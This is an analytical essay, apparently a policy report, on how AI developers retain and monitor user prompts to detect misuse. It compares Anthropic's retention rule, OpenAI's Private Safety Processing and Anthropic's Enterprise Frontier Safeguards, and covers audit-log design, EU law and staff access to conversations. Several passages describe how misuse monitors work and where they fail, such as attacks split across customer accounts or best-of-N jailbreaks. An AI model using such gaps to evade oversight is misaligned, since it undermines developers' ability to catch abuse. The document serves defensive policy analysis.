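So a shorter window can still be useful if the firm lowers the threshold to suit it. The firm then loses ten points of detection and gets ten times as many false alarms, though still very few. Anyone assessing necessity should compare windows using the best detector for each, since a detector that works with one window may be useless with another.

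None of these three rules needs the text of the sessions, because they only count marks. Each mark records only the date, the account and the fact that the sign appeared. The firm could delete the content immediately and keep the marks for 45 days. Anthropic already did something like this for its ordinary ZDR customers, deleting their content but keeping the results of its safety classifiers.

Marks work only when the overseer knows in advance what to mark. The overseer would mark neither question in Houze's example unless somebody had already thought of that combination. The marks could be more detailed, such as "asked what security tools can detect", but a few months of those would amount to a summary of the customer's work. If the text is stored, the overseer can go back to it with a new question.

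Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes a similar point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report. He says a system can't detect behaviour over time without storing something, so the disagreement is over how much raw content to keep besides the signals.

One option between keeping everything and keeping only marks is to keep just the traffic that a single-request check has flagged. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon does this for most of the OpenAI models on its cloud service, but keeps all traffic for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. It keeps the data for up to 30 days in both cases. Keeping only flagged traffic is much less intrusive than keeping everything, but it misses patterns made up entirely of requests that looked harmless.

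The firm could also keep a random sample. If it kept one session in ten, it would have about a 1 in 18,000 chance of holding at least five of the six faulty ones. Sampling whole accounts is far better for this purpose. If the firm kept every session from one account in ten, it would have a one-in-ten chance of holding all six.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Under a rule that took effect on June 9, 2026, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offers its "covered models" (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*). Covered models are the Mythos class and any later models that Anthropic judges similarly capable. The Mythos class includes Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5 but has extra safeguards, particularly for cyberattacks and biology.

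The rule changed nothing for most users, because Anthropic already kept users' content on its consumer plans. It affected organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR), which had to turn on retention to use the models it covered but could keep ZDR for other models. On Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, the retained data stays with the cloud provider.

Anthropic's reason for storing content was that its classifiers can recognise best-of-N jailbreaking and larger campaigns, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, only by looking across many requests. It limited who could read the stored content and promised to delete it after 30 days, except for flagged material and anything the law required it to keep.

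Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In a risk report that Axios quotes, it wrote that the decision could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but that it considered retention "essential". A company that expects to lose customers over a policy probably believes its own reasons for it, but this doesn't show that Anthropic had looked hard for alternatives.

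The case for keeping content for some period is stronger than the case for keeping it for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic speaks of "a meaningful period of time" and never argues that the period must be 30 days. Three hundred variations of one prompt might arrive within an hour, and keeping content for a day would be enough to catch them, so 30 days looks too long for that kind of misuse. It looks too short for a slow espionage campaign, which could last for months.

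A necessity test would require Anthropic to state how much detection it would lose if it kept content for 7, 14 or 30 days. Other organisations have changed their retention periods. Flock Safety, a surveillance company, cut its period to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of abuse by police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

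### What customers objected to

Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 almost immediately, Kanchwala reports in *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. It blocked the model for internal use of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but kept the Claude models that still had zero data retention (ZDR) available.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that other customers generally accepted the safety argument but found it hard to use a model that came with data retention. Letting another company hold sensitive data meant notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts. Many also had to follow rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. They didn't mind a person checking a flag, as long as that person worked for them.

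The speed of the change also caused trouble. Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* criticizes Amazon for releasing the new models and the retention setting at the same time, without warning. A single API call could switch on retention for a whole account before the customer's security team or lawyers had heard of the feature.

These objections come mostly from large firms worried about their own legal duties. Those duties often exist to protect people like Tom, so his interests were indirectly represented to some extent. Nobody seems to have asked third parties what they thought. Tom might not have shared the firms' priorities, because when a firm insists that its own staff review a flag, the reviewers may know him.

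### Two designs that leave content with the customer

On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP). In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that checking requests one at a time was no longer enough, but said it could find patterns without letting its staff see the content. A day later, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic appeared to confirm reports that the company was preparing a similar system. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* reports that Anthropic had been working on it with more than 100 customers, so it can't have been merely a reply to OpenAI.

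Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1 and opened it as a public beta in November. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by November 23, business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

The table compares the two designs with the rule that EFS was meant to soften.

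| Step | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | With the customer, or with OpenAI in encrypted form | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer, if it chooses |
| What the automated system reads | Prompts and outputs from the past 30 days | Prompts and responses from related interactions | A rolling window of prompts and outputs |
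| What signal comes out | A flag on the content | For OpenAI, the type and severity of the risk; for the customer, a full alert | A "Safety Case" with no prompts or responses in it |
| Who receives the flag | The provider | Both | The customer |
| Who may investigate | Approved reviewers at the provider | The customer, which can choose to share content with OpenAI | The customer's own staff |

In all three arrangements, software reads the content and a copy is kept. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* makes clear that customers under EFS still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. "Zero" in ZDR has come to mean that the developer holds no data. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) objects that where a mandatory copy is stored is a separate question from whether one exists.

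The move is still an improvement for Tom, because his accountant already had his messages. Nadia may gain less, because the alert about her session now goes to her employer, who can read the stored conversation.

Who receives the flag also affects how much harm the system can stop. If a thief is using a firm's key, the firm is the victim and will want to act on an alert immediately. If the firm itself is running a fraud, an alert only warns it. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity and can decide whether to take action against the account. Anthropic might still notice such a customer through its checks on single requests, but it considers those checks inadequate.

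OpenAI's approach has drawbacks too. The company may have to decide whether to suspend a customer based on a category and a severity grade, without seeing what happened. A customer that appeals can choose to share the relevant content, but an innocent firm may then have to hand over the messages that ZDR was meant to protect, and Tom would have no say in that either.

Another possible weakness is in detecting patterns across companies. An attacker could ask about a software flaw from an account at one firm and about remote access from an account at another. When each firm's content is in its own storage under its own key, comparing the two requests is harder than in one central store. The developer could compare the signals from each firm instead, but the two halves of the attack might not produce any. This is a general difficulty with splitting up data, and the companies may have found ways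 to reduce it.

### Who can use them

The private designs don't cover everybody. EFS is for eligible organisations, PSP is for eligible business customers, and people on consumer ChatGPT plans never had ZDR. An EFS customer that stores its own data pays its cloud provider for the storage. It also needs people to handle the alerts, and a bank can find them more easily than a small accountancy firm can. A firm like Nadia's could end up with the ordinary 30-day rule, and the protection of Tom's messages would then depend on the size of the firm he chose.

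OpenAI can also store content itself. In its developer documentation, it reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after telling them in writing. It then applies Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly "Eyes Off", which keeps encrypted content in OpenAI's systems, where automated checks can use it but staff can't review it unless the law requires them to. According to the documentation for one service, OpenAI may also keep flagged content and a sample of requests. Both companies consider it sometimes necessary to keep content, and both let some customers hold it themselves, so their positions are closer than the August headlines suggested.

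Agents that run on the developer's own computers are a larger gap. OpenAI lists its agents service as ineligible for both ZDR and Private Retention. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but the service's operating data stays until someone deletes it. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes similar terms for Claude Managed Agents. Session transcripts remain until the customer deletes them, unless the customer hosts the agents itself. The companies keep this content so that an agent can resume its work. For customers of these services, a 30-day monitoring rule adds little to what the developer already holds, and a necessity test applied only to monitoring would miss most of the stored data.

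### Hiding data from the computer's operator

Encrypting content with the customer's keys protects it in storage. But an automated monitor can't look for patterns in encrypted text, so it has to work on a readable copy. Whoever runs the computer could, in principle, read that copy too.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. It uses processors that set aside a protected area of memory, often called an enclave, which stays encrypted as far as the rest of the machine is concerned. The operating system and the administrators can't see inside. The processor can also prove what program is running there, through a procedure called remote attestation. Applied to a monitor, it would work like this:

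1. The developer loads the monitoring program into the enclave.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The customer's system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version it has approved.
4. If they match, the customer's system sends the decryption key to the enclave, and the monitor reads the content there.
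5. Only the permitted signal comes out.

If the developer swapped in a program that copied conversations to its staff, the fingerprint would change and the customer's system would not send the key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes using the same method to protect the developer's secrets, by decrypting the model only inside the enclave.

The guarantee has limits. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, reports that Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services of this kind. But it argues that they don't provide the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption, because users still have to trust, among others, the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring systems. Attestation can prove that an approved monitor is running, but not that the monitor reveals only what it should. Somebody has to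 read the program to check that, and a developer may not want to publish it in case attackers learn how to avoid detection.

Updates make this harder because each new version of the monitor has a new fingerprint. The customer must either approve every update or let the developer approve them on its behalf. Approving every update is slow when a new kind of attack appears overnight, while delegating approval requires much of the trust in the developer that the system was meant to make unnecessary.

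OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention confidential computing in their announcements of PSP and EFS, so the announcements are not evidence that either design relies on it. OpenAI is interested in it, though. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without making routine staff access the default. He lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining problems, and calls the field an open area of exploration.

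EFS gets some separation more simply. Pogorelec reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and all the data stays in the provider's environment. Anthropic can't read the content because it doesn't run the machines. The customer trusts Amazon or Google instead, and may already trust that company with the rest of its records.

Customers can check for themselves where the stored content is and who holds the keys, and their own access logs should show when the provider's system opened it. It is much harder to check what the system then did with the text. The Next Web noted in August that outsiders could not yet test OpenAI's claim that its system traces patterns without anyone at the company reading the content. OpenAI promised a technical white paper, and its documentation now refers to one. A white paper can explain how the system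 should work, but customers would need attestation or an independent audit to know that the running system matches that description. Gogia thinks the architecture is entirely feasible and that verification is the hard part.

Tom can't check any of it. He has no account, no keys and no access log.

### Was the retention necessary?

The best argument for Anthropic's rule is that the test counts only available alternatives. In June there was no working EFS. Checking requests one at a time was less intrusive but missed the attacks Anthropic was worried about, so it wasn't an equal substitute. A developer that had just released a much more capable model could reasonably keep content for a month while it built something better. On this view, Anthropic behaved as the test requires, because it adopted a less intrusive design within months of finding one it thought would work.

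Critics can answer that Anthropic chose the release date. A company that launches a product before building the safeguards for it can't easily argue that no better safeguards were available. The components were already familiar, since companies have long stored data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and Gogia says the security industry has worked from derived signals for a generation. Anthropic could have consulted its 100 customers before June and released the model to them later. That would have delayed a commercial product, but avoiding such a delay is a weaker reason for storing other people's correspondence than reducing the risk of a cyberattack.

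Anthropic's later actions make its claim that retention was "essential" harder to accept in full. When it announced EFS in September, it gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. On Amazon's platform, that exemption runs to December 31, 2026. Stolen credentials were one of Anthropic's main reasons for monitoring, and thieves steal them from respectable companies too, so the exemption carried a risk even if Anthropic may have thought that large, well-known companies were unlikely to misuse the models themselves. It seems to have weighed the risk and judged several months of weaker detection tolerable for these customers, and it could have made the same judgement in June.

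On the whole, the critics have the better argument about the customers Anthropic was willing to exempt three months later. Initial retention is easier to defend for unknown customers with no track record, provided that Anthropic treated it as temporary and kept looking for something milder. Those customers are also the least likely to qualify for the milder design now.

Whether central storage fails the necessity test today depends on how its detection rate compares with that of the private designs, and no public figures compare them. The earlier example of four monitoring regimes assumed that storage with the customer (regime C) and storage with the developer (regime D) would each detect 93% of harmful tasks. Nobody outside the companies knows whether that is true of EFS or PSP. If splitting the content between customers made a system miss attacks spread across several of them, the developer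 could argue that the private design was milder but not equally effective. The strong version of the test would then allow the developer to keep everything centrally.

Either company could test this by planting attacks. It could script 100 campaigns, some within one company's account and some spread across several companies, and run each against single-request checks, a central store and customer-held stores. If the central store caught 93 and the customer-held stores caught 90, that would be little evidence that central storage works better, because chance could easily produce a gap of three. If customer-held stores caught 90% of the attacks within one company but only 40% of those spread across several, the developer would have a reason to share more signals between the stores, and perhaps to keep some content centrally. It would still have no reason to keep a customer's content centrally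 when that customer's own store was enough to detect the harm.

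## What an audit log needs to contain

A detector and an audit log need different records, even though the content a firm keeps for a detector also records what its agent did. A detector looks for patterns that nobody has noticed yet, so it needs text, most of it recent. When somebody complains, perhaps months after the event, the firm uses an audit log to establish what happened. The log has to last, and outsiders have to be able to trust it, but it may need very little text. If Nadia's firm uses a single store for both, it will keep the details of Tom's hospital appointment for as long as it keeps the proof that its agent wrote to him.

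### What an investigator has to reconstruct

Suppose Tom complains that the agent's reply named another client. An investigator will want to know who set the task, which tools ran, what they changed and whether anybody approved it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each action an agent takes:

| Field | For the reply to Tom |
|---|---|
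| Intent | The model proposed sending this email |
| Policy check | The firm's rules allowed it |
| Human approval | None, because Nadia had given standing permission |
| Execution | The mail tool ran with this recipient and text |
| Effects | The mail server accepted the message |
| Context | The agent had read Tom's mail and the calendar |
| Code | The versions of the agent and its tools |
| Delegation | No other agent asked for the email |

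Most of these fields don't need to include any of Tom's words. Other designs list similar fields. *Mandato* (2026), a scheme for signed permissions, has each log entry cite the exact version of the permission behind an action, which would help if Nadia later changed hers. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) draws on earlier compliance work to add that software should write each entry when the event happens instead of reconstructing it at the end of the task.

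Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the chain of thought out of the log because reasoning varies between models and versions, logging it raises privacy problems, and a developer's contract may forbid it. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, instead log coding agents' prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results in full. They point out that someone can ask a human programmer about a mistake afterwards, but an agent's session ends and leaves no one to question. That is a good reason to keep more, at least for a while. But even their design keeps the full session logs separate from a short signed statement, which names the accountable owner and the outcome and refers to the logs by location and hash (a short code computed from the text).

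A log with more text can also be harder to use. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated agent logs and compared a text search with a search of labelled fields. In a search for one policy check, the text search returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while the field search returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and used a very plain text log, so a good commercial system would probably narrow the gap.

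### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Nadia's agent answers mail and books meetings, so it probably isn't high-risk, though it probably would be if the firm used it to screen job applications.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record "events" automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. Under *Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, providers (the companies that put a system on the market under their own name) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers.

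None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the three articles without changing their wording. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

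For most systems, the Act requires logs to record events and does not mention content. It specifies input data only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, where the log must include the input that produced a match. Otherwise, as appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. *Record keeping* lists finding the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour among the uses of a log, so a provider could argue that it needs to log the inputs themselves, though a reference to a separate store would often be enough.

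*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for a different reason: many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what and who was supposed to check it. If so, Nadia's firm would learn more from a record that nobody reviewed the reply than from the reply itself.

### Six months against the right to erasure

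The GDPR's storage limitation rule allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, for example when it no longer needs the data. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the Omnibus restates that, with narrow exceptions, the Act leaves the GDPR unaffected.

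If Tom asks the firm to erase his data, it needs a reason to refuse. The GDPR allows an organisation to keep data that it must process under a legal obligation or that it needs for legal claims. For a high-risk system, the legal-obligation exception probably covers the event log for at least six months. It is much less likely to cover the text of Tom's messages, since the Act doesn't require keeping that text. The Act doesn't require any logging for Nadia's ordinary assistant, so the firm would have to justify keeping even the event log by its own interests.

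Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the European Commission, can also order companies it supervises to retain all data it considers necessary for checking compliance. Such an order cannot recover data that a company has already deleted.

### Logs that reveal a deletion

An audit log is weak evidence if the firm under investigation could have rewritten it. Engineers deal with this by chaining the entries with hashes. Changing a single character of an entry changes its hash, and each new hash also depends on the one before:

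hash of entry 42 = H(hash of entry 41, contents of entry 42)

H is the function that computes the hash. If someone deletes entry 41, entry 42 still depends on a hash that no remaining entry produces, so the deletion can be detected. Someone who controls the whole log could hide the deletion by recomputing every later hash, so the firm should regularly give the latest hash to an outside party.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten points. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten deletions but missed the deletion of the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 revealed that one too. To detect a firm that showed different people different versions of its log, they also had to publish a hash of each batch, which they did on a public blockchain. The system added about 48 millionths of a second per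 event, and publishing the hashes cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events, so cost is not a good reason to go without a tamper-evident log.

A hash chain doesn't reveal events that never reached the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. For Nadia's firm, the mail server's list of sent messages may be better evidence than any record the agent's software keeps.

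### Erasing the content and keeping the chain

If Tom's message is part of entry 41, the firm can't erase it without breaking the chain, and an honest erasure will look the same as a cover-up. The firm can avoid this by keeping the message in a separate encrypted store and putting only a hash of it in the chain.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that clears the encrypted content when the retention period ends, but keeps every row of the log and adds an entry recording the deletion. The hash chain can still be verified because the hashes never covered the encrypted content directly. An auditor can see, for example, that the agent sent an email at 10:14 and that the firm later erased the text on schedule.

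A firm can also erase content by destroying the key that decrypts it. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the software computes each entry's key from a key for the whole batch. Deleting only one entry's key doesn't erase its content, because anyone with the batch key can recompute that key. The firm has to destroy the batch key, which also makes the content of up to 99 other entries unreadable unless the firm first re-encrypts what it wants to keep. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether this satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and how easily someone could link the remaining metadata to a person.

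The hash can also reveal information. If the log contained a hash of the recipient's address alone, someone with the firm's contact list could hash all 400 addresses and find Tom's almost instantly. The usual remedy is to mix a long random number into each hash and store that number with the content. Once the firm deletes both, nobody can recover the address by guessing.

### Sorting the fields one by one

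Encryption and deletion protect data that have already reached the log. Oswal (2026), in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*, tries to keep most data out of the log. The paper describes a working system that approves or refuses agents' actions on behalf of companies. Such a system needs some information about an email to decide whether the agent may send it, and it needs a permanent record of the decision. Oswal argues that neither task requires the whole email.

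In the paper's example, an agent is about to email Jane Doe at a customer's company, with two attachments and the subject line "patient 778812 discharge summary".

1. Software on the company's own side computes a hash of all the details it has: recipient, subject, size and attachments. It does this before removing anything.
2. The software sorts each field into one of three tiers. The size identifies nobody, so it passes unchanged. The recipient and attachments matter to the rules but could identify someone, so they pass in reduced form, as the domain after the @ sign and a count of two. No rule uses the subject line, so it stays where it is.
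3. The software also sends a hash of the sorting table it used. The approval system compares this with its own table, to catch an outdated or altered one.
4. The approval system decides on the basis of the domain, the size and the number of attachments.
5. The permanent log records the type of action, the decision, the rule that applied and the two hashes.

An auditor who later obtains the original details can hash them and check whether the hashes match. Because the first hash covers the full details, the company can change which fields it discloses without invalidating old entries. Unclassified fields stay with the company, so forgetting to classify one makes a rule fail instead of leaking data.

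Oswal sorted 19 fields from five types of action. Eleven passed unchanged, six only in reduced form, and two were withheld. The eight that were reduced or withheld, 42% of the total, included the most identifying fields. The rules came from the system's own reference set, and the system runs only in a few private pilots, so another company's proportions could be quite different.

Testing also showed that an early version leaked identifiers in file paths. It was supposed to strip them but recognised only certain formats, so it left "patient-record-778812" intact. Dropping the last part of every path fixed this. Rules can therefore no longer depend on a file's name or type, which seems a fair tradeoff.

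An administrator could still move the subject line into the first tier, which would send it to a permanent log with every email, and no refusal or alert would reveal the change. Companies can set a limit on their own side to prevent this, but it is off by default. The log also relies on the company not to falsify the first hash, which its own software computes. The evaluation measures how much the system discloses, but doesn't test whether an investigator could solve a real incident with the information that remains.

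### One email in three versions

The reply to Tom gives some idea of that. Suppose Tom writes from the domain of his own small bakery, and the agent's reply offers him Tuesday at three, "after the Harlow meeting", which gives away the name of another client. The firm could log the email in three ways:

| | Full content | Domain and hash | Event type only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and user | 10:14, Nadia | Same | Same |
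| Approval | Standing permission, no review | Same | Same |
| Action and result | Email sent, server accepted it | Same | Same |
| Recipient | Tom's full address | The bakery's domain | Nothing |
| Message | The full text | A hash of the address and text | Nothing |

These are the questions each entry can answer:

| Question | Full content | Domain and hash | Event type only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the task, and did anyone approve the email? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
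| Did the email leave the firm? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did it go to Tom and not to one of his staff? | Yes | With a copy of the email | No |
| Is the copy that Tom has produced genuine? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Did it name another client? | Yes | With a copy of the email | No |
| Where did the agent find that name? | No | No | No |

The event-only entry is enough for a firm that wants its log only to establish who was responsible, but it is useless in a dispute over what the email said.

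The middle entry serves nearly every purpose the full text does if a copy of the email exists somewhere, as it usually will in the firm's sent folder and Tom's inbox. The full-content log is then mostly a third copy, and storing it for these questions fails the necessity test. The exception is when the agent, or someone who hijacked it, deleted the firm's copy and the recipient can't or won't produce theirs. The hash has to cover only the address and the text, in a fixed format, because mail systems often add footers and one extra character would prevent a match.

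The middle entry doesn't keep Tom anonymous. The domain of a large public mail provider would reveal almost nothing about him, but the domain of a small bakery is practically enough to identify its owner. The firm could replace the domain with "outside the firm" and still answer the second question.

The investigator can't answer the last question from any version, because the email doesn't show where the name came from. Answering it requires the calendar entry that the agent read. If the log included a hash of each source, as Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, the investigator could confirm which version of the calendar the agent saw, provided the firm still had it.

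### Not knowing what will matter

Each of these designs assumes that the firm can list its questions in advance, and investigators object that it can't. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that collecting less data can leave logs without the detail needed to trace an incident, and that it may be unclear beforehand which measurements will matter for judging how bad the harm was. Under their guidelines, companies should record the inputs and outputs needed to understand the sequence of events, but collect only what is strictly necessary. They list how to balance the two as an open problem.

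They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. If agents are similar, a firm that saved content only when a monitor raised a flag would have no saved content for more than a third of its incidents.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list which records help to identify which causes of an incident. Metadata, the agent's actions and its reasoning can help identify every kind of cause they consider, from faulty training to a misread message. Users' prompts and outside information help mainly with problems in the task or its surroundings, though re-running the incident requires the model's complete inputs. They recommend that companies store complete logs for an initial period by default and extend that period if an investigation opens. The initial period could be longer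 for agents with riskier jobs, such as making purchases.

Some questions come up in every incident, including who set the task, what ran and who approved it. A firm can record the answers in a log without much text and keep it for six months or longer. Nobody can predict the other questions, so the firm needs to keep the content for a while too, but not permanently. The chance of a new question never quite disappears, and if it were reason enough to keep content, the firm could never delete anything. Keeping the log apart from the content lets the firm set a different retention period for each, and suspend deletion of the relevant content as soon as somebody complains.

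Some content will still be gone when a complaint arrives late, and how much that matters depends on who else has a copy. If Tom complains five months later, he can produce the email, and the firm can use the hash to check whether it is the one the agent sent. If the agent had instead overwritten a file that only the firm possessed, nobody outside the firm could supply the missing version. The firm therefore has more reason to keep content for actions that leave no copy elsewhere than for emails like Tom's.

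## When may people at the developer read user data?

If a developer keeps content to catch misuse or investigate incidents, its employees may be able to read it. But they can answer many safety questions using statistics, or the category that a monitor assigned to a flag, without opening a user's conversation. Under a necessity test, an employee may read the conversation only if these less intrusive kinds of access wouldn't work as well.

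### From statistics to open browsing

Suppose the developer's monitor flags Nadia's errand as a possible hijacking because her agent searched a mailbox and then wrote to an outside address. The developer could give its staff any of five kinds of access, listed from least to most intrusive.

| Access | What the employee sees | What a person can add |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | Hijacking flags at accountancy firms doubled this week | Asking whether attacks have increased or the monitor has gone wrong |
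| Category and severity | "Possible hijacking, 3 out of 5" on the firm's account | Deciding which cases are urgent and whom to contact |
| Redacted excerpt | The tool calls, with placeholders for names and health details | Clearing obvious false alarms |
| Flagged conversation | Everything, including Tom's hospital appointment | Judging intent and context |
| Open browsing | Any conversation, flagged or not | Noticing harms that no monitor looks for |

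Human readers are especially useful for clearing false alarms. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use Claude, to check the company's safety classifiers. They found that the classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players who listed their creatures' combat statistics, mistakes that a person can recognise in seconds.

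Reviewers could often tell from an excerpt whether a flag is genuine. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 flags, of which 50 are genuine (the numbers are invented). Reviewers who open every flagged conversation will read 950 innocent ones. If they start with excerpts and can dismiss 700 false alarms that way, they will open only 250 innocent conversations. Excerpts work as well as full conversations only if reviewers don't dismiss genuine cases too. The developer can check this by having a second reviewer read a small sample of the dismissed conversations in full.

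Redaction works best when the software uses the same placeholder for the same person throughout. A reviewer could then see that Nadia asked for a message to "Person 1" and that the agent wrote to "Person 1", without learning Tom's name. Redaction works badly for threats, because if a user describes killing "Person 1", the reviewer may need the name to tell whether the victim is a neighbour or a character in a novel.

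Open browsing is the hardest to justify. A person may notice a kind of harm that nobody built a monitor for, but reading at random is unlikely to turn up anything rare. Someone who reads 1,000 conversations has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in a million. Software that groups similar conversations can do better. Anthropic's system found a network of accounts that were all asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the company's rules, so an employee browsing them would probably have seen nothing wrong.

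### What the developers allow

Under Anthropic's rules for business customers of its most capable models, none of its staff can by default read the conversations it keeps for 30 days. Only a small set of approved reviewers can read them, through a controlled process. Anthropic gives an automated flag as an example of what can trigger a review, so there may be other triggers. The system logs every instance of access, and reviewers can't suppress or change the log. This deters reviewers from reading conversations out of curiosity only if somebody checks the log, and eligible organisations can get their own access logs to do so.

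When businesses build on OpenAI's models, OpenAI by default keeps monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs through either zero data retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring, a milder option under which features that need stored data still work.

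OpenAI can withdraw these options for particular models after notifying the customer in writing. One clause, Safety Retention, allows this when it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep any content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its usage policies or the customer's agreement, and its staff may read that content. The customer's other content is unaffected.

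The clause is narrower than a general right to read, because it requires a reason, a notice and a flag. But although OpenAI needs a severe risk to invoke the clause, its staff may then read content flagged for any possible breach, however minor. If OpenAI suspected that someone at Nadia's firm was planning a cyberattack, a necessity test would let staff read only content with flags that could bear on the attack.

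A separate exception covers suspected child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans the images and files that customers submit and keeps any image its classifier flags as possible abuse material for manual review, even if the customer has zero data retention (ZDR). American law requires online services to report apparent abuse material once they know about it. A false report could put an innocent parent under investigation over a photo meant for a doctor, so manual review before reporting protects the user as well as the child. The exception is also narrow, because it depends on what the image appears to show and doesn't let anyone read the rest of the customer's work.

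The rules are looser for personal accounts. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains that the company looks for violations with automated systems, acts on user reports, and may have its team review flagged content. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's account don't normally see the teenager's conversations. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the company may alert them if its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, and it then shares only what parents or emergency services need to protect the teenager.

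| Arrangement | What can lead to a person reading | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business default | A flag | Logs last up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| OpenAI, ZDR | Suspected child sexual abuse images | No other content in the monitoring logs |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | The same images, or a legal requirement | Encrypted logs |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | A possible breach of policy or contract | Advance written notice |
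| Anthropic, business use of its most capable models | A flag, for example | Approved reviewers, an access log, 30 days with exceptions |
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | A flag | A right to appeal against penalties |
| Claude, personal accounts (as of 2024) | Limited purposes, such as enforcing the rules or auditing safety systems | A small number of employees |

### Why businesses can keep readers out

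Many business customers can almost completely prevent the developer's staff from reading their data, but most consumers can't, because few of the products that Kochar and colleagues audited let users opt out of human review.

The best argument for treating businesses and consumers differently is that a business's own staff can investigate alerts, as they do under Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A person using ChatGPT at home has no security team, and if that person is causing the harm, sending them the alert would achieve nothing. Businesses are also easier to identify and have signed contracts that they could lose. The network of keyword accounts that Tamkin and colleagues found was abusing the free version of Claude.

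This is a good reason for the developer's staff to read some flagged conversations from personal accounts, but it doesn't justify giving consumers weaker safeguards. A tamper-proof log, a small approved team, a rule that reviewers start with an excerpt, and telling users afterwards would protect consumers too, with little or no loss of detection. OpenAI says only that it *may* notify users when it takes action against them, so users might never find out that a reviewer read and cleared their conversation.

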